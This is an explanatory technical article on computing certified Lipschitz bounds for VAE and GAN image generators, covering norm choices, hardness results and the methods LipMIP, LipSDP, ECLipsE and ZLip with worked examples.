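# Certified Lipschitz bounds for neural network generators such as VAEs and GANs

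## What does the Lipschitz constant of an image generator measure?

An image generator is a neural network that turns a short vector of numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the network can magnify the distance between two codes, measured as the distance between their pictures divided by the distance between the codes. If the constant is small, neighbouring codes always give similar pictures, whereas a large constant means that a slight move from at least one code changes the picture a great deal.

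Such generators are trained in one of two ways. A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs an encoder, which maps an image to a probability distribution over codes, with a decoder, which maps a code back to an image. After training, the decoder alone makes new images from randomly drawn codes. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator maps random codes to images, a second network (the discriminator) scores how real each image looks, and training adjusts the generator to raise that score. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) describes both VAE decoders and GAN generators as deterministic networks applied to standard Gaussian random numbers. The word "generator" can therefore refer to either. Diffusion models run a network many times to produce one image, so a bound for a single pass does not directly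 cover them.

The generators with published certified bounds are small by present standards. In *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, Jordan and Dimakis (2021) trained six VAEs and two GANs on MNIST, and the same number on CIFAR-10. MNIST's handwritten digits have 28 × 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers, and CIFAR-10's colour photographs have 32 × 32 pixels in three channels, or 3,072 numbers. The GANs take codes of 100 numbers. The paper gives a code length of 20 for the VAEs, but its layer lists show several of the decoders with an input size of 50.

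### Distances between codes and between pictures

A norm measures the size of a vector, and three norms matter here. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the ℓ2 or Euclidean norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest absolute value. Write g for the generator, k for the length of the code and n for the number of pixel values. Given a norm α for codes, a norm β for pictures and a region X of code space, the Lipschitz constant is

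L(g, X) = sup ‖g(x) − g(y)‖β / ‖x − y‖α, over all pairs x ≠ y in X.

Here "sup" means the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. Mathematicians usually use the same norm for inputs and outputs. In their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) call using two different norms non-standard but useful for certifying neural networks.

For generators, Jordan and Dimakis measure changes in the code with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change in any one coordinate, and changes in the image with the ℓ1 norm, which is the summed absolute change over all pixels. Suppose that an MNIST generator with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 500 in these norms. If no code coordinate moves by more than 0.01, the pixels change by at most 5 in total. That could mean a change of about 0.006 in every pixel, which is too little to notice, or five pixels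 that flip from black to white. Two MNIST images can't differ by more than 784 in total, so a constant of 500 is informative only for code moves smaller than 784/500, or about 1.6.

### From pairs of codes to the Jacobian

For a smooth generator, the Lipschitz constant can be expressed using the Jacobian at individual codes instead of comparisons between pairs of codes. The Jacobian J(x) is the n × k matrix whose entries are the rates at which each pixel changes with each code coordinate. Its operator norm ‖J(x)‖ is the largest value of ‖J(x)v‖β over all directions v with ‖v‖α ≤ 1, which is the fastest rate at which the image can change as the code moves from x at unit speed. Over a convex region, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest operator norm of the Jacobian in that region.

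To see that the constant cannot be larger, walk in a straight line from x to y and add up the changes on the way:

g(y) − g(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + t(y − x)) (y − x) dt.

The norm of the integrand is at most the largest operator norm times ‖y − x‖, so the norm of the integral is too. The Lipschitz constant also cannot be smaller than the largest operator norm. At any code x, let v be the unit vector that J(x) stretches most. As t shrinks to 0, (g(x + tv) − g(x))/t approaches J(x)v, so the ratio for the pair x and x + tv comes arbitrarily close to the operator norm at x.

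The region must be convex so that the straight segment from x to y stays inside it. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) states its general theorem for any open region, but its proof also integrates along the segment. Without convexity the equality can fail. For example, a function that is 0 on one piece of a disconnected region and 1 on another has zero derivative everywhere in the region but still changes between the pieces. Boxes and balls are convex, so the condition is not a restriction in practice.

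Many generators use the ReLU activation, max(0, x), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. At such kinks, Clarke's generalised Jacobian replaces the ordinary one. It is the set of all weighted averages of the limits that the Jacobian approaches from nearby smooth points. The norm of a weighted average never exceeds the largest norm among the matrices being averaged, so the maximum need not include the kinks. *LipBaB* (2021), a paper on exact computation, also makes this point.

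In the generator norms, ‖J(x)‖ is the fastest total pixel change when every code coordinate moves at unit speed, either up or down, because the worst direction v always has entries of +1 or −1. A code of 20 numbers has about a million such sign patterns, and a code of 100 numbers has about 10³⁰. Adding up the absolute values of all the entries of J(x) quickly gives an upper bound, but ignores every cancellation between coordinates.

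### What the generator norms imply for Euclidean distance

Jordan and Dimakis give several reasons for their choice of norms. The ℓ∞ norm is standard in work on certified robustness, and their method carries boxes through the network in both directions, which suits ℓ∞ on the code and ℓ1 on the picture. A bound with ℓ1 on the picture also covers every other ℓp norm there. The Euclidean constant follows in two lines:

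‖g(x) − g(y)‖₂ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(y)‖₁ ≤ L ‖x − y‖∞

L ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ L ‖x − y‖₂.

A vector's Euclidean length is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries and at least the largest of them. Any bound L in the generator norms therefore also bounds the Euclidean Lipschitz constant.

A Lipschitz constant that uses the ℓ∞ norm for codes and the ℓ1 norm for images can be up to √(nk) times the Euclidean constant, where n is the number of pixel values and k is the length of the code. This is because the ℓ1 norm of an image can be √n times its Euclidean norm, and the Euclidean norm of a code can be √k times its ℓ∞ norm. The maximum factor is about 125 for a 20-number code and an MNIST image, and about 554 for a 100-number code and a CIFAR-10 image. A linear generator reaches the maximum if every coordinate moves every pixel equally, while the two constants are equal if a single coordinate moves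 a single pixel. If the columns of the Jacobian are random, orthogonal and of equal length, the factor is already roughly four fifths of its maximum. A constant of several thousand in the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms may therefore correspond to a Euclidean constant in the tens, so figures from papers that use different norms are not directly comparable.

### All codes, one region, or a few sampled points

The global Lipschitz constant covers all pairs of codes, including codes that a Gaussian draw would almost never produce, while a regional Lipschitz constant covers only the pairs inside one stated region. For example, Jordan and Dimakis use boxes that extend 0.05 in each coordinate around the encoding of a test image or, for GANs, around a random code. A local sensitivity estimate is computed from gradients or differences at a finite number of codes and does not guarantee anything about the codes in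 between.

The function z² shows how a sampled estimate, a regional constant and a global constant can differ. Its slopes at the sampled points 0 and 0.5 are 0 and 1, which suggests a constant of 1. The regional constant from −1 to 1 is 2, and no finite constant exists over all real numbers. A ReLU network, by contrast, always has a finite global constant because each of its layers has one. Many papers, including *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022), call the regional constant "local", which can be confusing because it covers every pair of points in the region. *diffGHOST* (2026), a method for generating synthetic movement traces with a VAE, relies on this coverage. If a box of codes has diagonal d and regional constant L, every output from the box lies within L·d/2 of the output at its centre.

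Salmona and colleagues proved that a generator must have a large global constant if its data fall into well-separated groups, or modes, so a large constant is not in itself a defect. If a generator turns Gaussian codes exactly into an equal mixture of two round Gaussian clouds, each with standard deviation σ and with centres a distance D apart, its Euclidean constant is at least σ·exp(D²/8σ²). With σ = 1, this minimum is about 90 at a distance of 6 and about 268,000 at a distance of 10. It also applies to the constant in the generator norms, which is at least as large as the Euclidean one. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) argues similarly that networks that generate actions must stretch the latent space to cover many separate modes, and that too tight a limit on the constant makes them drop some modes. However, the generator is steep between the modes,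 and a small region well inside one of them may have a far smaller constant.

For a single region, the quantities line up as follows:

sampled Jacobian norm ≤ true regional constant ≤ certified bound.

The left inequality holds because the constant is the largest Jacobian norm over the whole region and a sample covers only part of it. The right inequality holds because a certified bound is, by definition, a number proved to be at least as large as the constant.

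Randomly sampling gradients gives a lower bound, on the left side of the chain. Two methods aim to compute the exact value in the middle: LipMIP (2020), by Jordan and Dimakis, which uses an integer-programming solver, and LipBaB (2021). Three others give upper bounds, on the right. Fast-Lip (2018) tracks an interval for each quantity in the network, LipSDP (2019) uses semidefinite programming, and ZLip (2021), also by Jordan and Dimakis, replaces Fast-Lip's intervals with zonotopes, shapes that can record how quantities vary together. CLEVER (2018) estimates the maximum by extrapolating from sampled gradients, so its result can be too low or too high. When Jordan and Dimakis checked it against exact values, it was too low on one set of small networks and too high on another.

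Even the left inequality can fail in practice. PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for which PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at zero although the true slope is 1. They proved that this failure affects only a vanishing share of possible network weights. A more ordinary mistake is to replace the operator norm at each sampled code with the sum of absolute entries, which can make the supposed lower bound exceed the true constant.

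A toy generator with one code number and two pixels, g(z) = (z, |z|), illustrates the chain. Between two codes of the same sign, both pixels change by the distance between the codes, so the ratio in the generator norms is 2. Codes of opposite sign give a smaller ratio, so the constant is 2. (The Euclidean constant is √2, so the conversion here loses the full factor √(nk).) An estimate from the single pair −1 and 1 gives 2/2 = 1, because the first pixel changes by 2 and the second does not change.

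An upper bound can be computed by building the same function from two ReLU units, with z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) and |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Over a region around zero, either unit may be on or off, so their slopes a and b can each range from 0 to 1. The first pixel then has slope a + b, which is at most 2, and the second has slope a − b, which is at most 1 in size. Bounding the pixels separately gives 3, so the estimate, the true constant and the bound satisfy 1 ≤ 2 ≤ 3. The estimate is low because the chosen pair straddles the kink. The bound is high because the calculation includes the case where both units are on at once, which no code can produce.

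A low estimate from sampled latent codes doesn't rule out that a generator's image changes sharply at a code nobody sampled. Only a proved bound rules that out for the whole region. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021) note in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* that, in other kinds of model, stronger attacks later broke defences that had seemed sound in experiments but had no proof.

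## Why is the exact constant hard to compute, and what do general-purpose methods offer instead?

With the on–off state of every unit fixed, a ReLU generator is an affine map with a single Jacobian. A unit changes state only where its input crosses zero, so the network divides code space into flat-sided pieces, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm among the pieces inside the region. There can be too many pieces to check. If the first hidden layer has 100 units, each defines a hyperplane in code space, and together they can cut a 20-dimensional space into about 7 × 10²⁰ pieces, which later layers divide further.

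### Finding the worst pattern of active units

The difficulty already appears in a network with one hidden layer and one output, f(x) = w₁ReLU(m₁·x) + … + wₗReLU(mₗ·x). Its gradient at x is the sum of the vectors wᵢmᵢ over the units that are on, meaning those with mᵢ·x > 0. If the vectors mᵢ are linearly independent, every on–off pattern occurs at some x, so the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector obtained by summing a subset of the wᵢmᵢ. Picking the subset one vector at a time can fail, because a vector that shortens the current sum may still belong to the subset with the longest sum. Trying every subset would mean checking about 10¹⁸ of them for a network with only sixty hidden units.

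Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that deciding whether a network's Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at most a given number is NP-hard, even with one hidden ReLU layer. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every such network. Their proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, minimising a concave quadratic function over a hypercube. Such a function has a minimum at a corner, and the number of corners doubles with each added dimension, as the number of possible on–off patterns does with each added ReLU.

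Jordan and Dimakis showed that even approximating the constant is hard for networks with one output and the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm on the input. Their result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that no algorithm solves the logic problem 3SAT in sub-exponential time. If so, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true constant, for any fixed c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. The theorem describes how this factor grows as networks get larger and does not give a figure for any one size. The proof relates the constant to the size of the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two joined by an edge, which is among the hardest quantities to approximate.

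Both theorems apply to generators, since a network with one output is a generator with one pixel. More pixels add another difficulty, because even for a single known Jacobian, computing the exact norm from ℓ∞ on the code to ℓ1 on the image is NP-hard in general.

These worst-case results do not rule out good bounds for particular networks and small regions. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that polynomial-time algorithms can compute the regional constant to any accuracy once the radius is small enough. A neuron is unstable if the computed bounds cannot show that it is always on or always off across the region. With u unstable neurons, the region contains at most 2ᵘ activation patterns.

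### Exact computation with LipMIP and LipBaB

LipMIP hands the search to a solver for mixed-integer programs, which maximise a linear function under linear inequalities while restricting some variables to whole numbers. The work lies in writing backpropagation as such inequalities. LipMIP first computes an interval from l to u for the input z of each ReLU unit over the region. If the interval contains zero, a variable a that may be only 0 or 1 records the unit's state:

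l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ ua.

A positive z forces a = 1 and a negative z forces a = 0. At z = 0 both values are allowed, which matches the kink. Backpropagation multiplies a gradient entry y by a, and a product of two variables is not linear. But if y lies between P and Q, four linear inequalities define the product s exactly:

Pa ≤ s ≤ Qa

y − Q(1 − a) ≤ s ≤ y − P(1 − a).

The constraints force s = y when a = 1 and s = 0 when a = 0. Once every layer is in this form, the solver maximises the gradient norm. It computes upper bounds by letting undecided states take fractional values, so stopping it early still gives a certified bound.

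Jordan and Dimakis formulate the program for one output and extend it to several. For an ℓ1 norm on the image, one can add a variable between −1 and 1 for each pixel value, because the total absolute change equals the largest sum obtainable by choosing a sign for each change. An MNIST generator then needs 784 extra variables and a CIFAR-10 generator needs 3,072. The intervals from P to Q must cover all combinations of signs, so they widen, which weakens the solver's intermediate bounds.

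LipBaB uses branch and bound. It computes an upper bound on the Jacobian norm over the whole region, then picks an unstable neuron, one that may be on for some inputs in the region and off for others, and splits the region into a part for each case. It bounds both parts and next splits whichever part has the largest bound. The search can stop when the part with the largest bound has no unstable neurons, because its Jacobian is then known exactly. In the worst case, every split doubles the work. A method of this type that keeps an interval for each Jacobian entry needs 15,680 intervals for an MNIST generator with a 20-dimensional latent code, and 307,200 for a CIFAR-10 generator with a 100-dimensional one.

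Jordan and Dimakis valued LipMIP mainly for computing the exact Lipschitz constants of small networks, which could then be used to check faster methods. They did not expect it to scale to large image classifiers. A year later, they used ZLip to bound the Lipschitz constants of generators.

### Multiplying the layer norms

The cheapest certified bound multiplies one number per layer. Suppose that two codes are a distance D apart. The first layer's biases cancel when one output is subtracted from the other, so its weight matrix W₁ can stretch the distance to at most ‖W₁‖D, where ‖W₁‖ is the largest singular value. ReLU never increases a distance. The second layer receives two points at most ‖W₁‖D apart and can stretch that by at most ‖W₂‖, and so on through the network:

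L ≤ ‖W_N‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

Luo and colleagues prove the general case, for any functions applied one after another. Other activations contribute their own constants to the product. Luo and colleagues correct the sigmoid's constant from 1, a value found in earlier papers, to ¼, which reduces the product by a factor of four for a generator that ends in a sigmoid. For convolutional layers, Scaman and Virmaux compute the largest singular values by automatic differentiation, without writing out the matrix.

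The bound is loose because the change that one layer stretches most rarely comes out in the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) has a true constant of 1. The first layer turns a step of 1 into the hidden change (3, 2), which has length √13. The second layer subtracts the second entry from the first, so it stretches (1, −1) most, by a factor of √2. The bound is the product, √26, or about 5.1. But when both hidden units are on, they move along (3, 2), and the subtraction shrinks that change to 1.

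Scaman and Virmaux estimated how much the product can overestimate the constant because of this misalignment. If the leading singular vectors of neighbouring layers point in random directions and each layer is wide, even the most favourable on–off pattern retains only about 1/π of their alignment. Five weight matrices have four activation layers between them, so the product could be too large by a factor of π⁴, or about 97. That figure assumes that each matrix stretches one direction far more than any other, which is the most favourable case for improving on the product.

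Kuang and colleagues identify further reasons the product can be too large. In their example, y = ReLU(1000x) feeds z = ReLU(−1000y). The product is a million, but the true constant is 0 because y is never negative and z is therefore always 0. The product also depends on how the weights are scaled. Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged but can greatly inflate the product. On a three-layer MNIST classifier with 100 units per layer, choosing better scales lowered the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a semidefinite method described below, reached 17.88 in nearly five minutes. The gap here is modest, but Kuang and colleagues also cite published cases in which the product was more than 10²⁰ times too large.

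SeqLip, also by Scaman and Virmaux, treats each activation layer separately and searches for the on–off pattern that best aligns the matrices on either side. In tests reported in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025), SeqLip took about half a second for five layers of 10 units but exceeded the ten-minute limit with 20 units per layer.

To apply the product bound to a generator, each layer's output must be measured in the same norm as the next layer's input. One option is to use the ℓ∞ norm between hidden layers and the ℓ1 norm for the output image. The last factor is then at most the sum of the absolute values of all the final weights, which tends to grow with the number of pixels. Kuang and colleagues constrain image autoencoders with a product bound during training, which is close to the generator case because an autoencoder contains a decoder. In GAN research, people usually limit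 the discriminator's constant.

### LipSDP: from slope limits to a matrix inequality

Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP in 2019 to keep track of how layers interact. It relies on one fact about each activation. Between any two inputs, the average slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by Δv and its output by Δz, then

Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

LipSDP multiplies each of these inequalities by a non-negative number, adds them up and looks for a combination that proves a bound on the output. For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), let Δz₁ and Δz₂ be the changes in the two hidden units. The multipliers 2 and 3 give the identity

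9Δx² − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)² = 2Δz₁(3Δx − Δz₁) + 3Δz₂(2Δx − Δz₂) + (3Δx − Δz₁ − Δz₂)² + Δz₂².

The first two terms on the right are non-negative because of the slope limits, and the last two because they are squares. The output change Δz₁ − Δz₂ is therefore at most 3 times Δx in size, which certifies a constant of 3, compared with 5.1 from the product.

In general, the leftover terms are a sum of squares exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalue. For one hidden layer with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, this is the block matrix with rows (L²I, −½W₁ᵀΛ) and (−½ΛW₁, Λ − W₂ᵀW₂), where Λ is a diagonal matrix of the multipliers. The block matrix's entries are linear in L² and Λ, so finding the smallest L² is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle. Deeper networks add one block row per layer, and only neighbouring layers share non-zero blocks.

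No choice of multipliers can bring the bound for the example below 3, because the slope limits allow the first unit to be on while the second is off, even though both switch at x = 0. Changing the second unit to ReLU(2x − 10) makes this happen for x between 0 and 5, and the true constant is then 3. LipSDP returns 3 in both cases because biases don't appear in its inequality. Kuang and colleagues show that on ReLU networks, ignoring biases can loosen the bound by a factor proportional to the width at each layer, and these factors compound with depth.

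The original paper offered several forms of Λ. LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per unit, and LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, which is faster but looser. A third variant allowed a full matrix with terms that link pairs of units, but it is unsound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) cites counterexamples reported by Pauli and colleagues and keeps Λ diagonal to avoid them. The linked terms assume that the difference between two units' changes obeys the same slope rule as a single unit's change. Suppose that both inputs rise by 1 while one unit is on and the other is off. The inputs' changes differ by 0 but the outputs' changes differ by 1, so the rule would require 1 · (0 − 1) ≥ 0, which is false. Of these variants, only LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer, which keep Λ diagonal, therefore give certified bounds.

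Network size is the main practical limit on semidefinite methods. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, still describe full semidefinite certificates as growing with the total number of neurons. Xu and Sivaranjani say LipSDP's computation time grows exponentially with depth, but their timings look closer to cubic. With 60 units per layer, doubling the depth from 10 to 20 layers raised the time from 28 to 211 seconds, a factor of about 7.6.

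Generating larger images barely enlarges this program, because the final weights enter only through W_NᵀW_N, whose size depends on the last hidden layer and not on the number of pixels. However, LipSDP bounds the Euclidean constant, and turning that into a guarantee in the generator norms requires multiplying by the full factor of √(nk). Even a perfect Euclidean bound could therefore end up more than a hundred times too high.

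### ECLipsE and smaller regions

ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani published in 2024, replaces the large matrix inequality with a chain of small ones. For ReLU it starts with M₀ = I and computes, for each hidden layer in turn,

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ.

The bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_N M_{N−1}⁻¹ W_Nᵀ. For fixed multipliers, the chain is equivalent to the large inequality. ECLipsE loses accuracy because it must choose each Λᵢ while looking only one layer ahead. In return, its running time grows roughly in proportion to depth. The ECLipsE-Fast variant needs no solver because it uses a single multiplier per layer, given by a formula. The matrices Mᵢ matter because they carry information forward. When ul Abdeen and colleagues separate the layers completely, the best value for each layer is its squared largest singular value, which gives the product of norms again.

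ECLipsE-Gen-Local extends the chain to a ball around a chosen input. At each layer, it bounds the range of each unit's input over the ball, then uses that range to narrow the unit's slope limits. A ReLU unit whose input keeps the same sign throughout the ball has a slope of exactly 0 or 1. If this holds for every unit in a layer, the layer is affine on the ball, and the method merges it with the next one without loss. The "Acc" version solves a small semidefinite program per layer with separate multipliers for the units, "Fast" uses one multiplier per layer, and "CF" uses a formula.

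Xu and Sivaranjani compared these methods on random ReLU networks with five inputs and two outputs. The table gives each method's Euclidean bounds for two networks with 60 units per layer. The product of the layer norms was 2,694 for the 20-layer network and 106,596 for the 25-layer one.

| Method | Region | Bound, 20 layers | Seconds | Bound, 25 layers | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | all inputs | 1.615 | 211 | 7.947 | 417 |
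| LipSDP-Layer | all inputs | 4.264 | 102 | 30.627 | 186 |
| ECLipsE | all inputs | 4.849 | 37 | 34.150 | 44 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | all inputs | 24.092 | 0.04 | 270.349 | 0.05 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local-Acc | ball of radius 1 | 3.830 | 55 | 0.002 | 36 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local-Fast | ball of radius 1 | 4.689 | 23 | 26.923 | 34 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local-CF | ball of radius 1 | 22.579 | 0.3 | 205.990 | 0.3 |

A certified bound for a ball can be larger than one for all inputs, even though the true constant for the ball can't be. On the 25-layer network, the regional bound is smaller by a factor of several thousand. On the 20-layer network, however, the Acc version certifies 3.830 for the ball, while LipSDP-Neuron certifies 1.615 for all inputs. Acc's bound is also larger than LipSDP-Neuron's on 11 of Xu and Sivaranjani's 20 small networks, although they describe Acc as matching or beating LipSDP-Neuron. Both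 bounds are valid, so anyone who can compute both can use the smaller one.

A second experiment used progressively smaller balls around one input of a network with 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLU units (with slope 0.01 instead of 0 for negative inputs). Automatic differentiation gave a Jacobian norm of 0.001539 at the centre, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant over every ball around that input. The product of layer norms was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. The Acc bound was about 938,000 at radius 1 and 84,700 at radius 1/5, then dropped to 0.0090 at radius 1/25. At radius 1/3125 it matched the Jacobian norm at the centre to all reported digits, so the constant for that ball is known to that precision.

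At radius 1 the same two numbers differ by a factor of about 600 million, but this gap does not show whether the bound is loose or the network is steep somewhere away from the centre. The quality of the method also matters at small radii. The CF bound was still about 600,000 at radius 1/3125. Even the Acc bound rose slightly as the radius shrank, from 0.00211 at 1/125 to 0.00221 at 1/625, although the true constant cannot be higher on the smaller ball because it lies inside the larger one.

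Xu and Sivaranjani's other test networks were MNIST classifiers with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, whereas a generator usually has far more outputs than inputs. For one of these classifiers, the Fast bound fell from 78.7 at radius ½ to about 17 for a typical image at radius 1/256. Like LipSDP, the ECLipsE methods need more computation when the hidden layers are wider, but hardly any more when there are more outputs. At 70 layers, ECLipsE took 164 seconds with 60 units per layer and 771 seconds with 120. A generator's layers usually get wider towards the output image, and a convolutional layer can have thousands of units. Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional networks to future work. ZLip needs neither semidefinite programs nor a conversion from Euclidean norms, because it bounds the constant directly in the generator norms.

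## How is a certified bound for a generator computed?

ZLip runs a generator's forward pass and backpropagation on whole sets of vectors. The forward pass starts from a set containing every code in the region and gives a range for the input to each neuron. The backward pass starts from every possible weighting of the pixels and ends with a set of gradients in code space. The certified bound is an upper limit on the ℓ1 norm of the gradients in that set. In their survey, Luo and colleagues classify such methods as derivative bound propagation.

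### One gradient for all pixels

Each of the n pixel values gets a weight between −1 and 1, and these weights form the vector p. The weighted sum p·g(x) is a single number. Its gradient with respect to the code x is the vector-Jacobian product J(x)ᵀp, which backpropagation computes without forming the Jacobian.

If the code moves in direction v, the total rate of pixel change is ‖J(x)v‖₁. As in LipMIP's extension to several outputs, this equals the largest value of p·J(x)v over all weightings. Exchanging the two maximisations gives

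max_v ‖J(x)v‖₁ = max_p max_v (J(x)ᵀp)·v = max_p ‖J(x)ᵀp‖₁,

where all entries of p and v lie between −1 and 1. In the generator norms, the Lipschitz constant is therefore

L(g, X) = sup ‖J(x)ᵀp‖₁, over all x in X and all p in [−1, 1]ⁿ.

Jordan and Dimakis state the result for any pair of norms. The weight vector p ranges over the unit ball of the dual of the image norm, and the dual of the code norm gives the size of the vector-Jacobian product. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are each other's duals, so the weights here form a hyperbox. For a GAN with a 100-number code, each vector-Jacobian product has 100 entries, however many pixels the image has.

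### Why the result is a guaranteed bound

Write the generator as a sequence of layers, with h₀ = x and

tᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ,  hᵢ = σ(tᵢ).

Backpropagation then multiplies the pixel weights by one matrix after another, from right to left:

J(x)ᵀp = W₁ᵀD₁W₂ᵀD₂ … W_NᵀD_N p.

Each Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of layer i's activations at the code x. The last one, D_N, holds the slopes of the sigmoid or tanh that keeps pixel values within a fixed range.

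ZLip computes a set for every quantity in these formulas. In the forward pass, each set must contain every output the layer can produce from the previous set. These sets give an interval from l to u for each neuron's input, and that interval gives a range for the neuron's slope. In the backward pass, each set must contain every product of a slope in its range and a vector in the previous set.

The bound is valid for any code x in the region and any weighting p. Since x lies in the starting set, the values it produces at each layer lie in that layer's set. The slopes at x therefore lie in their ranges, and every intermediate product of the backward pass lies in its set. J(x)ᵀp lies in the final set, so its norm cannot exceed the bound. This argument holds for sets of any shape. If a set is larger than necessary, the bound may rise, but it remains valid.

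The bound is guaranteed only if each slope range includes every slope the neuron can take. A ReLU's slope is 1 if l ≥ 0, 0 if u ≤ 0, and anywhere from 0 to 1 if the neuron is unstable. The slope of a sigmoid or tanh is greatest at 0 and decreases on both sides. Its minimum over an interval is at the end farther from 0, and its maximum is at the nearer end unless the interval contains 0. Jordan and Dimakis's printed formula for the maximum always uses the nearer end. On the interval from −2 to 3, this would give 0.07 for tanh, when the true maximum is 1. The formula in *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) covers the case where the interval contains 0.

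### Hyperboxes and zonotopes

Both shapes start from a vector y whose entries vary independently between −1 and 1:

H(c, r) = {c + r⊙y}

Z(c, E) = {c + Ey}.

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A hyperbox H has a centre c and a half-width for each coordinate. A zonotope Z has a matrix E in place of the half-widths, and one column of E can move several coordinates at once. Every hyperbox is a zonotope with a diagonal E.

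An affine map v → Av + b acts on them as follows:

H(c, r) → H(Ac + b, |A|r)

Z(c, E) → Z(Ac + b, AE),

where |A| contains the absolute values of A's entries. The new zonotope is exactly the image of the old one. The new hyperbox is only the smallest box around the image, which is usually larger. Convolutions are affine too, so the same rules cover convolutional generators.

The i-th coordinate of a zonotope ranges over cᵢ plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in row i of E. The maximum of a linear function a·v over the zonotope is a·c + ‖Eᵀa‖₁. These formulas make zonotopes practical because ZLip can compute the range and the maximum without an optimisation solver.

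### Fitting a parallelogram to each neuron

An activation function bends a zonotope into a shape that isn't a zonotope. ZLip encloses the bent shape by approximating each neuron's activation with a straight line λt + q and adding a margin μ. To do this, it multiplies the neuron's row in the matrix E by λ and adds a column that contains μ in that row and 0 elsewhere.

On a graph of the activation, the line and its margin form a parallelogram with two vertical sides. The best choice is the smallest such parallelogram that contains the curve between l and u. Jordan and Dimakis find it by drawing the convex hull of the curve. The margin μ is half the hull's greatest vertical height. The line passes through the midpoint of the hull where it is tallest, with a slope that lets the parallelogram's top and bottom edges touch the hull without cutting into it.

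For an unstable ReLU, the hull is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is tallest at t = 0. This gives

λ = u/(u − l),  q = μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

On the interval from −1 to 1, the line is t/2 + ¼ and the margin is ¼. A stable ReLU is already linear, so it needs no margin and no new column. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) bounds the unstable ReLU with the same two parallel lines. The parallelogram between them includes negative outputs, which ReLU cannot produce. At t = −1 its lower edge is at −½, whereas a hyperbox would correctly start at 0. Zonotopes therefore don't always give narrower ranges than hyperboxes in the forward pass.

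Tanh is concave for positive inputs, so if l ≥ 0, the lower edge of the hull is the straight line between the curve's endpoints, with slope λ. The hull is tallest where tanh has the same slope, at t* = artanh(√(1 − λ)). For inputs from 0 to 1, λ is 0.76, t* is 0.53 and the margin is 0.04. If the interval includes both negative and positive inputs, tanh is convex on one part and concave on the other, so ZLip numerically finds the points where straight edges of the hull meet the curve and widens the parallelogram to cover the numerical error. DeepZ, an earlier zonotope method, already used the smallest parallelogram for ReLU but a larger one than necessary for tanh.

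The backward pass needs one more parallelogram, for multiplying by an uncertain slope. Suppose that an entry s of the backward set ranges from −r to r and the neuron's slope d from α to β. The products ds fill two triangles that meet at 0. The smallest parallelogram around them has

λ = (α + β)/2,  q = 0,  μ = (β − α)r/2.

For an unstable ReLU, ZLip replaces ds with s/2 ± r/2. In the generator norms, every backward range is symmetric about 0 because the pixel weights start out symmetric, the transposed weight matrices add no biases, and q is 0.

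Each unstable neuron adds a column to E in both passes, so larger regions take longer as well as giving looser bounds. Jordan and Dimakis suggest that pruning columns could limit the growth but leave this to future work.

### Bounding the norm of the final set

The backward pass ends with a zonotope in code space, and the last step is to bound the largest ℓ1 norm of any vector in it. Jordan and Dimakis prove that this is equivalent to computing a matrix norm from ℓ∞ to ℓ1, an NP-hard task known as the Grothendieck problem. For a zonotope centred at 0, this means choosing a sign for each row and column of E to maximize the signed sum of its entries. A semidefinite relaxation is guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.783 of the answer but can be slow.

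ZLip instead uses a linear-programming relaxation, which replaces |t| on the interval from l to u with the straight line between its endpoints:

|t| ≤ (u + l)t/(u − l) − 2ul/(u − l).

The remaining problem is to maximise a linear function over a zonotope. The formula above solves it in time proportional to the number of entries in E.

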